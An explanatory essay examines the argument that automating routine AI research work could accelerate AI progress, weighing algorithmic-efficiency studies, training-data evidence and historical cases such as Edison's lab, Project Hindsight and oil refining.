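# The "perspiration" argument: would automating routine AI research speed up progress without new ideas?

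## What is the perspiration argument?

The perspiration argument is that progress in artificial intelligence will accelerate and compound as AI systems take over the labour of AI research, even if they never learn to choose good research directions. Its supporters reason that the field advances mostly through incremental engineering, and that AI can now do much of that engineering. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, set out the idea in May 2026 in *Automating AI Research*, issue 455 of the newsletter Import AI. A month later, Marina Favaro and Clark made a stronger version of the case in *When AI builds itself*, an essay for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company. The name comes from Thomas Edison's saying, quoted in both texts, that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration.

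### How developers build a large model

The argument depends on what AI researchers do all day, and the companies with the most capable models publish little about that. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account. It documents six language models along with their data, code and training logs.

The largest of the six has about 375 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, it learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Pre-training uses most of the compute (computing power), so the team made its main decisions beforehand through small experiments. Mid-training added about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text and raised the amount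 the model can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000. For post-training, the team made five specialist copies, including one for search and another for tool use. Each copy attempted tasks, a checking program scored the results, and training made the copy more likely to repeat what had worked. The team then merged the copies into one model, found in testing that it performed poorly in unfamiliar software set-ups, and trained it further on examples of those.

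Much of the trouble came from things breaking during training. The big model's prediction error kept jumping during pre-training, with almost no warning, and 40 times the run had to rewind well past its latest saved copy. Size alone does not explain this, since a model with 7 billion parameters needed 43 such rewinds over a longer run and one with 32 billion needed only 13. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes two problems with another model, the 102-billion-parameter Solar Open. When its engineers went from 16 servers to 60, measured training speed fell by 22%, and they had to retune the software repeatedly to recover it. A bottleneck in reading the data files also stretched start-up to more than eight hours. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes similar work, including debugging at 2 a.m., as the part that published research leaves out.

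### Routine work and direction-setting

Favaro and Clark divide the making of a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting results, choosing what to try next). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between research engineers and research scientists. The report came out of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025.

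The perspiration argument needs a slightly different cut. Running an experiment that someone else has fully specified is research, yet it takes little judgement. Deciding what a software team should build is engineering, and it takes a lot. So the useful division is this one:

- **Routine research work**, the perspiration, is writing and debugging code, running experiments, tuning settings and fixing what breaks at larger scale, once someone has set the goal.
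- **Direction-setting** is choosing which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to drop an approach.

Favaro and Clark take their examples from office work. A newcomer is told "The export button isn't working, please fix it", which is routine work. The most senior people ask "What should the team build next quarter?", which is direction-setting. *K2-Horizon* includes both kinds. Relaunching a run after a jump in the error is routine. Choosing the mix of training text was direction-setting, because the team had to decide how far to trust the scores of small trial models. It relied on the scores it predicted for full-scale training rather than the small models' scores, and those predictions favoured more web text. Skill at choices like this is called research taste, and it shows in how often the experiments a person picks turn out to have been worth running.

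### Clark's version: Lego rather than relativity

Clark thinks AI research is mostly more like building with Lego than like discovering general relativity, Einstein's complete rethinking of gravity. Researchers take a system that works well, scale up some part of it, such as the data or the compute, see what breaks, find the engineering fix, and scale it up again. Clark thinks very little of this calls for ideas from far outside the field. Much other work consists of rerunning old experiments with new settings. Intuition helps in picking the settings, but a machine can search through them too, and researchers have long had programs that search for better network designs.

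Clark allows for exceptions, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each token. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters at a time. Ideas this big made it far cheaper to develop AI with the same results, but Clark says they come along only occasionally.

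In the May text, Clark thinks it a safe bet that even uncreative AI systems can drive their own improvement, though more slowly than systems that also come up with new ideas. The comparison is with more inventive AI, not with today's pace of research, and Clark does not quantify the difference. Clark gives a chance of about 60% that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor, with no human involved, by the end of 2028, but only 30% for 2027. The 2027 figure is lower because research seems to need some unorthodox ideas that AI has not yet supplied in a major way, so in Clark's view perspiration may not be enough to take people out of the process.

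### Favaro and Clark's version: steering more work

The June essay takes the argument further, using it under the heading "What if we're wrong?" to answer an objection that Favaro and Clark raise against themselves. The objection is that choosing which problems to pursue, which humans still do, may be the work that matters most. They answer first with the May argument that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that in between people scale something up and fix what breaks. They say Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now does this kind of work well.

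Favaro and Clark then suppose that Claude never acquires good research taste. Their essay puts direction-setting at a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If people spend most of their hours on that fraction and leave the rest to Claude, they argue, each person can steer much more research than before. They write that "a conservative reading of our evidence still implies compounding acceleration". That evidence is mainly Anthropic's own productivity figures, and they give no measurement of the single-digit share.

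Put together from both texts, the argument has four premises:

1. Most AI progress is incremental: it comes from scaling systems up, fixing what breaks and trying variations.
2. AI can do this incremental work.
3. Direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work.
4. People whom AI frees from the rest can steer far more of it.

Therefore AI progress accelerates and compounds, even if AI never develops research taste.

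Simple arithmetic shows why premises 3 and 4 look so powerful together. Suppose a researcher spends two hours of a forty-hour week, or 5%, on setting direction. If AI takes over the other 38 hours, the researcher can set direction all week and steer up to 20 times as much work. This limit depends heavily on the share of time spent setting direction. A "single-digit" share could be 1%, which gives a limit of 100 times, or 9%, which gives about 11 times. These figures are upper limits on the amount of work steered, and they assume that the researcher's twentieth project of the week is as well chosen as the first.

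### The stronger claim next to it

None of the four premises requires AI to become good at setting research directions. Favaro and Clark consider that possibility separately, as the "less conservative reading" of their evidence. They suggest that research taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny, and they cite some early tests of research judgement in support. Clark's 60% forecast also belongs to this stronger claim. A good part of the perspiration argument's appeal is that it would still hold if AI turned out to have poor research taste, though the stronger claim would be weakened.

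The essay's three scenarios follow the same division. In the first, the trend stalls, perhaps because more data and compute don't produce good judgement, or because chips and electricity run short, and today's AI spreads through the economy. Favaro and Clark think this unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development while people still choose directions and judge results. The perspiration argument applies to this scenario, which they believe we are probably heading into. In the third, AI systems design and develop their own successors fully autonomously, which the essay calls recursive self-improvement, and the pace of progress depends largely on the supply of compute.

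### Where the argument can fail

Premise 3 is about how much of the work is direction-setting, but the conclusion is about progress, and a task's share of the hours can differ from its share of the gains. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers to describe their work. Planning and forming hypotheses seemed to take relatively little of a project's time, and coding and debugging a great deal, which fits the view that direction-setting is a small share of the work. But the planning was also vital, and one participant stressed that automating the same kind of task could matter a lot in one case and hardly at all in another, so counting hours might mislead. For example, a team might spend an afternoon choosing between two projects and then three months writing the code. If one of the projects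 was a dead end, choosing it would waste the three months.

More output also doesn't always mean faster progress. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, says in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that more AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". Some of the extra output piles up. Favaro and Clark report that human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once AI was writing so much of the code, and that employees now have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

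Compute is the more serious constraint. Favaro and Clark write that "large-scale research progress is mostly a function of tools and resources", which they take as a reason to expect acceleration. Yet AI that writes experiments faster does not create the chips to run them on. They grant that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes compute. If a laboratory's experimental compute (the part it uses to try out ideas, rather than to train or serve a released model) is already fully in use, extra labour lengthens the queue, and progress depends on who picks the next experiment, so research taste matters again. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes taste as a multiplier on compute, since a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips.

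A one-time speed-up raises the rate of progress to a new level, where it stays, whereas in a self-sustaining acceleration the rate keeps rising because of AI's own contribution, even without growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs.

One common measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If efficiency doubles every twelve months and automation cuts that to six, where it stays, the speed-up is one-time. If the same staff with the same chips get the doubling time down to six months, then four, then three, the acceleration is self-sustaining. Favaro and Clark's point about people steering more work supports only the one-time speed-up. Once AI does all the routine work, progress can speed up further only if AI gets better at that work, by enough to shorten the doubling time again. Calling the gains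 "compounding" assumes that this will happen. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Clark predicted only that AI progress would "speed up in coming years", which would be true in either case.

Toner and colleagues describe four ways that automation could play out, and three of them show where the argument might fail. In the "Amdahl's law" model, named after a rule in computing that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but people still have to come up with new research programmes, which limits the pace of everything else. Premise 2 is true in this model, but the gain described in premise 4 is much smaller than claimed. In the "expanding pie" model, progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution that AI cannot yet make. Research may move very fast, but the human share does not stay in single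 digits. In the "fizzle" model, AI automates more and more of the work, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, so capabilities level off. All four premises could then be true and the conclusion still false. The gains build on one another without limit only in the "explosion" model, where AI eventually takes over setting the direction too, so that model illustrates the stronger claim.

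In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, raised the further possibility that even full automation of AI research might only keep AI capabilities growing at their current rate. Early data may not settle which of these paths AI is on because, as Toner and colleagues point out, when nobody has yet run into a bottleneck, it is hard to tell whether there isn't one or whether it hasn't started to slow progress.

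## How much of AI's progress has come from incremental work?

Premise 1 of the perspiration argument is that most AI progress is incremental. Clark defends it by describing what researchers do between big ideas, but this doesn't show how much each kind of work has contributed. Measuring that requires a common unit for contributions as different as a new network design and a cleaner set of training text.

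### Counting improvements in compute

Researchers usually measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some score and the new one needs 50, the gain is 2.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used this unit to make the best-known estimate. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicts text from Wikipedia or from an older collection, the Penn Treebank. They began with a scaling law, an equation that gives a model's prediction error from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training data, D:

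error = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The equation has no term for better methods, so Ho and colleagues made it depend on the year. They multiply N and D by fixed factors for each passing year, as if a 2020 model had more parameters and more text than it really had. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the product of the two factors gives the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, efficiency would double every 8 months.

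In Ho and colleagues' preferred fit, efficiency doubled about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, their estimates imply a gain of about 22,000-fold, but they call this a naive extrapolation and observed no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Their method also assumes a smooth trend, so it is poor at separating individual innovations. They estimated that the Transformer produced a 7.2-fold gain (with a range of 3.3 to 45.7), or about a fifth of all the progress. That would leave four-fifths for other improvements, and if most of those were small, premise 1 would be well supported.

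### Two changes and a long extrapolation

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain by experiment. They started with ablations, swapping one component of a model for its older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth the size of the largest K2-Horizon model.

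Most of the gains were small. A newer way of encoding word order gave a gain of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula applied at each artificial neuron) gave 1.17. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, gave 1.87. A modern optimizer, the rule for updating the parameters, gave 1.67. Changing the schedule for the size of the updates made less than a 5% difference.

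The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four later refinements to the Transformer predicts a combined gain of 3.55×, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 1.33× when they reverted all four at once. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than a Model T because the parts don't fit. Reverting one part at a time can therefore make each part look more important than it was. Everything they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9×. Other researchers' estimates for changes the team could not test well, such as better data, brought the total to about 76×.

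That is far short of 22,000. But an ablation at one small size would miss any improvement that grows with compute, so Gundlach and colleagues also trained models over a range of sizes. They compared Transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) of about 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The LSTM, a leading design for language before 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to relate all the tokens to one another directly.

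The Transformer's error fell faster than the LSTM's as compute grew. According to the fitted curves, halving the part of the error that training can remove takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of error, 29 times as much to reach a lower one, and an estimated 77 times as much at the compute levels of 2017. Reverting the four later refinements hardly changed how fast error fell as compute grew, so unlike the switch to the Transformer, they help by about the same factor at any size.

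Gundlach and colleagues identified another scale-dependent improvement, a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. Under their rule, developers with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each in this example. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much this change helped at different levels of compute.

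Extending everything to the compute levels of 2023 gives this breakdown:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Doublings of efficiency | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Rebalancing data and model size | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The first two rows make up 88% of the doublings. Doublings (base-2 logarithms of the gains) are the right thing to count because the gains multiply, so their doublings add up to the total. Without the 2.6-fold gain, the total would drop from 3,360 to about 1,290, a loss of 62%. Without the rebalancing it would drop by 73%, and without the Transformer by 99.7%. Those losses add up to far more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the total. Counting doublings also matches the way people talk about the pace of progress. If efficiency doubles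 every eight months, a share of the doublings is the same share of the months.

The last row supports premise 1 even less than it appears to. It includes a factor of about 2, taken from other studies, for the mixture-of-experts design, which Clark lists with the Transformer among the rare big ideas. Without that design, all the smaller refinements together account for a factor of about 1.3, or 3 to 4% of the doublings.

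These figures rest on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped below about 10^17 operations, and the 2023 figure is for 1.3 × 10^22. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, described an earlier version of the paper as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". If the difference between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, the total of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 operations. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little about scaling LSTMs. The 3.7 for rebalancing assumes that developers followed the 2020 recommendation, and for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

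The 88% is more robust than the total. The two large changes still made up most of the doublings in every variation of the slope that Gundlach and colleagues tried. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000, but even if small improvements made up the whole difference, the two changes would still account for about 72% of the doublings in 22,000. The larger figure may itself be too high, because it assumes that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Ho accepts that a critique of this assumption by the economist Parker Whitfill is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

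Some of what looks like a stream of improvements since 2017 may be one improvement, the Transformer, combined with growing budgets. The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew largely because companies trained bigger models, and this would have happened without any further work on algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers.

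Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that cause and effect might also run the other way. Developers knew their compute was growing, which may be why they found improvements that help at large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for other kinds of improvements.

### Small gains in the GPT-2 speed run

The best evidence that small gains add up comes from a public contest. Entrants train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The original version used a model with 124 million parameters, and the target roughly matches the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

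The factor of 700 measures time on the same hardware, so it includes gains from getting more operations per second out of a chip as well as from needing fewer operations. According to two analyses cited by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to between 27 and 41 over seven years. Roughly half of the doublings in the 700 therefore seem to have come from using the chips better. That is still progress, and much of it is the kind of engineering Clark has in mind, but the factor of 700 isn't comparable with the 22,000 or the 3,360, which count operations.

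A METR researcher, with help from Claude, sorted the contest's 77 record-setting entries from May 2024 to March 2026. Together, the entries cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. "Shallow" changes, such as updating a software library or adjusting a setting, and "moderate" ones, which took some expertise, together sped up training by a factor of about 21. Measured in doublings, that is 89% of the total speedup, almost exactly the share that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to their two large changes.

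The two findings are compatible because every entrant started from a Transformer, so the contest began after the largest change had already happened. It shows that progress within an established design can come mostly from small steps. METR (2026) later interviewed two of the most prolific entrants and estimated that each 1% improvement takes very roughly 16 hours of labour, a figure that had stayed fairly stable since January 2025.

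More than half of the doublings came from applying something that other people had already worked out. Changes that entrants imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a factor of 6.7, compared with 3.0 for changes they adapted and 1.6 for changes they invented. One entry gained 30% by moving to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool. This was a shallow change for the entrant, but METR notes that the tool itself is sophisticated. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, the Muon optimizer, which developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2. Among later records the share of inventions rose to a third, perhaps because entrants had caught up with the published research.

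The record also leaves out everything that people tried without success, and a trick that helps a model with 124 million parameters may not help one a thousand times larger.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues measured prediction error on a single collection of text, so improvements in training data could not show up in their experiments. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, thinks those improvements account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Millidge's main example is that the open model Qwen3 performs vastly better than the older open model Llama 2, despite having almost the same architecture and training set-up. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's data, which is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks on which people test models. The data companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue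 of around $1 billion, and as far as Millidge could tell, most of it came from work for the large AI developers.

Millidge admits that this is a judgement from experience without detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models using the combinations of seven published training recipes from 2019 to 2025, beginning with GPT-2's, and seven public text collections from the same years. The 2019 collection holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 one draws on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model.

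At the largest budget tested, 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Measured in doublings, data contributed about two-thirds of the two gains combined. This split is approximate because the gains overlap, as they did in the ablations. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold gain, but replacing both the 2019 recipe and the 2019 data with their 2025 versions gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

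Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of that work made it possible to use more compute, by keeping big training runs stable or fitting them into memory, and an experiment with small models doesn't measure that benefit. Careful filtering also probably matters more for a small model, which has little capacity to waste, than for a large one. Their tests were ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice, and other tests might have favoured other data.

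In the Epoch AI essay, Ho guesses that efficiency, including gains from post-training, improves about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2-fold to 50-fold. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a gap. Ho thinks better data and a few scale-dependent changes both play a large part, but isn't sure they explain all of it. Models also kept improving in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, which data explains more easily than scale does.

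If much of the progress comes from data, premise 1 depends on what data work is like. Patel and Han report a remark by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements look like things automated researchers could find by repeatedly changing the data, training a model and checking the score. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Tülu 3 models, disagrees in *State of play of AI progress* (2025). Lambert also regards data as the foundation of algorithmic progress, but describes the work as poking around in the data, building intuitions and launching large runs on a hunch. For example, the Tülu 3 team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find rather than something anyone could have reached through step-by-step improvements.

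Both descriptions fit parts of the K2-Horizon project, where running the small trials was routine but choosing the mix of text was not. Greenblatt's version applies best where a small test is reliable.

### Post-training and reasoning models

All these studies concern pre-training, but many recent gains came from post-training. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding attempts that reach a correct result. The Epoch AI essay lists an estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. That is 3.3 doublings, more than the gain from rebalancing data and model size. An older estimate on the same list equates individual post-training techniques with 5 to 30 times the training compute. Nobody outside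 the companies has broken down the gains from post-training as Gundlach and colleagues did for pre-training, because developers publish little about the compute they use for it.

The little written on this question suggests that progress has come from both incremental work and new ideas. Millidge counts reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers as one of the few truly algorithmic changes of recent years. It also depended on data, because earlier training had to make models good enough to get some answers right before there was anything to reward. A great deal of labour followed, as companies paid doctors and other specialists to write questions and worked answers, and had people build replicas of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb for models to practise on. Lambert distinguishes improvements that make a model a bit better, which are crucial, from the kind of idea that led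 someone to train GPT-3 or to scale up reinforcement learning for o1.

### Is the Transformer an idea or routine work?

Whether premise 1 is true depends heavily on how one classifies a single invention, the Transformer. It looks like the clearest recent case of inspiration in AI. Yet attention already existed as an addition to networks that read text in sequence, and the inventors' main step was to keep attention and drop the sequential part. Someone determined to classify the Transformer as incremental work built from existing parts could do so.

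The Transformer also needed years of engineering. At the small sizes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, its advantage over the LSTM was a factor of about 8 to 29. The factor of 352 applies only at a scale that nobody could have reached without stable training methods, faster software and ways of spreading one model over thousands of chips. If the invention and the engineering were both necessary, it makes little sense to divide the gain between them.

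The rebalancing of data and model size is even harder to classify. According to later work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the 2020 recommendation was wrong because the models behind it were small, the parameter count left some out, and one setting stayed fixed when it should have varied. Correcting it took careful measurement, which is routine once someone has asked for it. But someone first had to doubt a published result, and deciding which results to trust is part of setting a research direction.

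Routine work's contribution to the 3,360 therefore depends on which advances count as ideas. If the Transformer, the rebalancing and mixture-of-experts all count, routine work produced 3 or 4% of the doublings. If only the Transformer counts, routine work produced 28%, and if none of them counts, it produced 100%.

A better test for the perspiration argument is whether people who only carried out assigned tasks would have produced the change. They clearly would have produced most of the shallow entries in the speed run, provided that others kept publishing things to import. They probably would have produced the rebalancing too, once someone had assigned the job of checking. There is little reason to think they would have produced the Transformer. Researchers in 2017 already had programs that search for network designs, but people still came up with the Transformer themselves.

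By that test, premise 1 is too strong for the whole period since 2012 but reasonable for the years between large changes. Progress in those years was real, though perhaps slower. Patel and Han found that better data and recipes within one basic design brought gains of a factor of 1.57 a year, which is a doubling about every 18 months. Ho and colleagues estimate a doubling every eight months for all pre-training progress. The comparison is loose, because the first figure comes from very small models and the second may be too high. Still, AI that could do only incremental work might be speeding up the slower kind of progress.

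## Did incremental work drive earlier advances in science and technology?

Modern AI has a short history with only a few large changes of design. Older technologies went through more, and economists and government agencies have spent decades trying to work out how much of their progress came from new ideas and how much from steady improvement. The best-known example is Edison's laboratory, from which the perspiration argument takes its name.

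### Edison and the light bulb

The percentages in Edison's saying varied between tellings. Today in Science History's *Thomas Edison Quotes on Genius* includes a version from April 1898 with no numbers: "Genius is not inspired. Inspiration is perspiration." According to *Quote*, a post on a linguistics mailing list, the 1% and 99% version was in print by 6 May 1901, but Scientific American gave the figures as 2% and 98% in December 1902. The same post quotes an older newspaper item with a split of one-tenth and nine-tenths. The Phrase Finder's *Genius is one percent inspiration, ninety-nine percent perspiration* relies on a magazine report from 1932, about thirty years after Edison supposedly made the remark.

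Nobody measured these figures, and the differences between them matter for an argument about automation. If direction-setting takes 10% of the work, automating the rest lets each person steer at most 10 times as much as before, compared with 100 times if it takes 1%.

Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, did a great deal of routine work. According to an article from the Association for Psychological Science, Edison made the light bulb, which others had invented, cheaper and longer-lasting. It took hundreds of attempts to find the bamboo filament that made the bulb a commercial success. A machine could do this kind of search, since each trial uses the same procedure and the result is easy to check.

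However, the search had a well-chosen target, a lamp with high resistance. The historian Thomas Hughes describes in *Networks of Power* (1983) how Edison designed the lamp as part of a system of generators and wires that had to compete with gas on price. Copper for the wires was a large expense. A lamp's power is the square of the current times its resistance, so a lamp with 100 times the resistance needs only a tenth of the current for the same power. The heat lost in the wires is also proportional to the square of the current, so it falls to a hundredth. Alternatively, the wires can have a hundredth of the cross-sectional area and lose the same amount of heat as before.

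Edison therefore wanted a high-resistance filament, while many other experimenters were working on low-resistance lamps. Hundreds of trials with low-resistance materials might have produced a durable lamp that was too expensive to connect. The calculation took far less time than the trials, but it determined whether they were worth doing. Menlo Park fits premise 4 quite well, because one person with many assistants could steer far more work than one person could do alone. But it is not evidence that the assistants could have done without the calculation.

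### Two government studies with opposite answers

In the 1960s, two parts of the US government tried to count the advances behind modern technology. The Defense Department wanted to know whether its research spending led to better weapons. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covers 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a cargo aircraft and a howitzer. Teams of scientists and engineers looked for science or technology in each system that its predecessor lacked. They asked the people who had used each new idea where they got it, then asked those sources the same question, and so on until they reached the originator.

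The teams counted "events", each consisting of a new idea and the early work that showed it was feasible. They documented 710, which they thought might be between a third and a half of what a more thorough search would find. In a 1967 article in Science, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who had led the project, classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3% were undirected science, meaning research outside any programme with a practical mission.

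Some of the other results resemble Clark's description of AI research. More than 85% of the technology events came after a group working on applications had defined the problem. Many also took place after development of the system had begun, including 41% of the events for the Lance missile and 60% for the Minuteman II. Development of Lance and at least two other systems started only after assurances that the necessary knowledge was already available. The Hindsight report attributes these mistaken assurances to engineers' overoptimistic extrapolation from past experience. Much of the new technology therefore came from solving problems that nobody had foreseen.

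The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, commissioned a study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) follows the history of five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in electronics), the video tape recorder, the oral contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique for studying short-lived molecules. About 70% of the events in these histories were "nonmission" research, done for the sake of knowledge rather than a practical purpose. Another 20% were mission-oriented research, and 10% were development and application.

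Each agency got an answer that helped justify its own budget, but both sets of numbers may still be right because the studies covered different periods. The Hindsight teams counted only work done since 1945, usually within about 20 years of the finished system. In the TRACES data, 70% of the nonmission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones.

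By a rough calculation, counting only events from the last 20 years lowers nonmission research's share in TRACES from 70% to about half, which is still far above 0.3%. Of every 100 events in TRACES, 70 were nonmission research, 20 were mission-oriented and 10 were development. The last 20 years included 21 of the nonmission events and about 12 of the mission-oriented ones. If they also included all 10 development events, nonmission research made up 21 of the 43 recent events, or 49%.

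Much of the remaining difference comes from what each study counted as an event. The Hindsight teams looked for what had changed since the previous weapon, so they left out everything that both generations of engineers knew. Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism were essential to these weapons, but engineers had learned them as students. Recent basic science could be left out for the same reason. According to the Manhattan Institute, Vannevar Bush, who directed American research during the Second World War, credited wartime advances to a backlog of prewar basic research. The TRACES researchers stopped counting once an innovation appeared, so they left out all the later work to improve it.

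Hindsight therefore mostly studied how existing kinds of weapon improved, while TRACES looked at where new kinds of technology came from. The GPT-2 speed run resembles Hindsight because every entrant began with a Transformer and most of the gains came from small changes.

Neither study measured routine work in the sense the perspiration argument requires. Whether research is "directed" depends on who wanted the result, not on how much judgement it took. By definition, every Hindsight event included a new idea, and some went against expert opinion. In a sample of important scientific contributions from outside recognised expertise, the teams found that the successful researcher had fairly often disagreed with colleagues about an approach, left the group and found new funding. The Hindsight report also warns against dismissing basic research. It argues that people who only wanted a smaller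 and tougher amplifier would hardly have invented the transistor without knowing the theory of electrons in solids.

### Better processes and new processes in oil refining

Industrial records allow a more direct comparison, because they show both what a new process achieved at first and what engineers gained by improving it. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, studied cracking, which splits the large molecules in heavy oil into smaller ones suitable for petrol. Companies introduced nine successful cracking processes between 1913 and 1950. Enos recorded how much labour, fuel, raw material and capital each of the main processes needed to make enough petrol for a given amount of transport, both when it first went into commercial use and when a new process was about to replace it.

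The first was the Burton process, which Standard Oil of Indiana introduced in 1913. By 1922, improvements had cut its labour needs by 84% and its fuel needs by 46%. The Tube and Tank process, which came next, needed 35% more labour than the improved Burton process and slightly more raw material, but it used less fuel and capital. Over the following 16 years its labour needs fell by 64%.

In 1938, a new Houdry plant used about two-thirds less fuel than the improved Tube and Tank process, but 25% more raw material and 43% more capital. Its main attraction was better petrol, with the higher octane rating that car makers were starting to design engines for. The Houdry process achieved this by using a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction. Fluid catalytic cracking followed in 1942.

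The shares below, calculated from Enos's figures, count halvings, just as the shares for AI counted doublings:

| Input per unit of output | Total reduction, 1913–1955 | Share from improving a process | Share from changing to a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 140-fold | 72% | 28% |
| Fuel | 13-fold | 80% | 20% |
| Raw material | 3.9-fold | 99% | 1% |
| Capital, in current dollars | 2.6-fold | 49% | 51% |

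The capital figure is misleading because construction costs more than doubled between 1942 and 1955, which hides some of the savings on equipment. When capital is adjusted using Enos's own index of construction costs, improvement accounts for about 77% of the reduction. The figures also leave out any improvements to the Houdry process after 1938, so the table counts everything between the first Houdry plant and the first fluid cracking plant as a change of process. This probably makes new processes look more important than they were.

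Enos concludes that improving a process mattered at least as much as introducing it, and that the improvements seem to have saved more inputs. A later study of refining, *Managing process innovation through incremental improvements* (1994), finds that incremental improvements also brought greater financial returns than the original innovations.

Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, found similar evidence in thirty years of detailed cost records from several DuPont rayon plants. Technical change explained a very high proportion of the rise in productivity. Economists usually cite the book for its finding that many minor technical changes together reduced costs by more than the major ones did.

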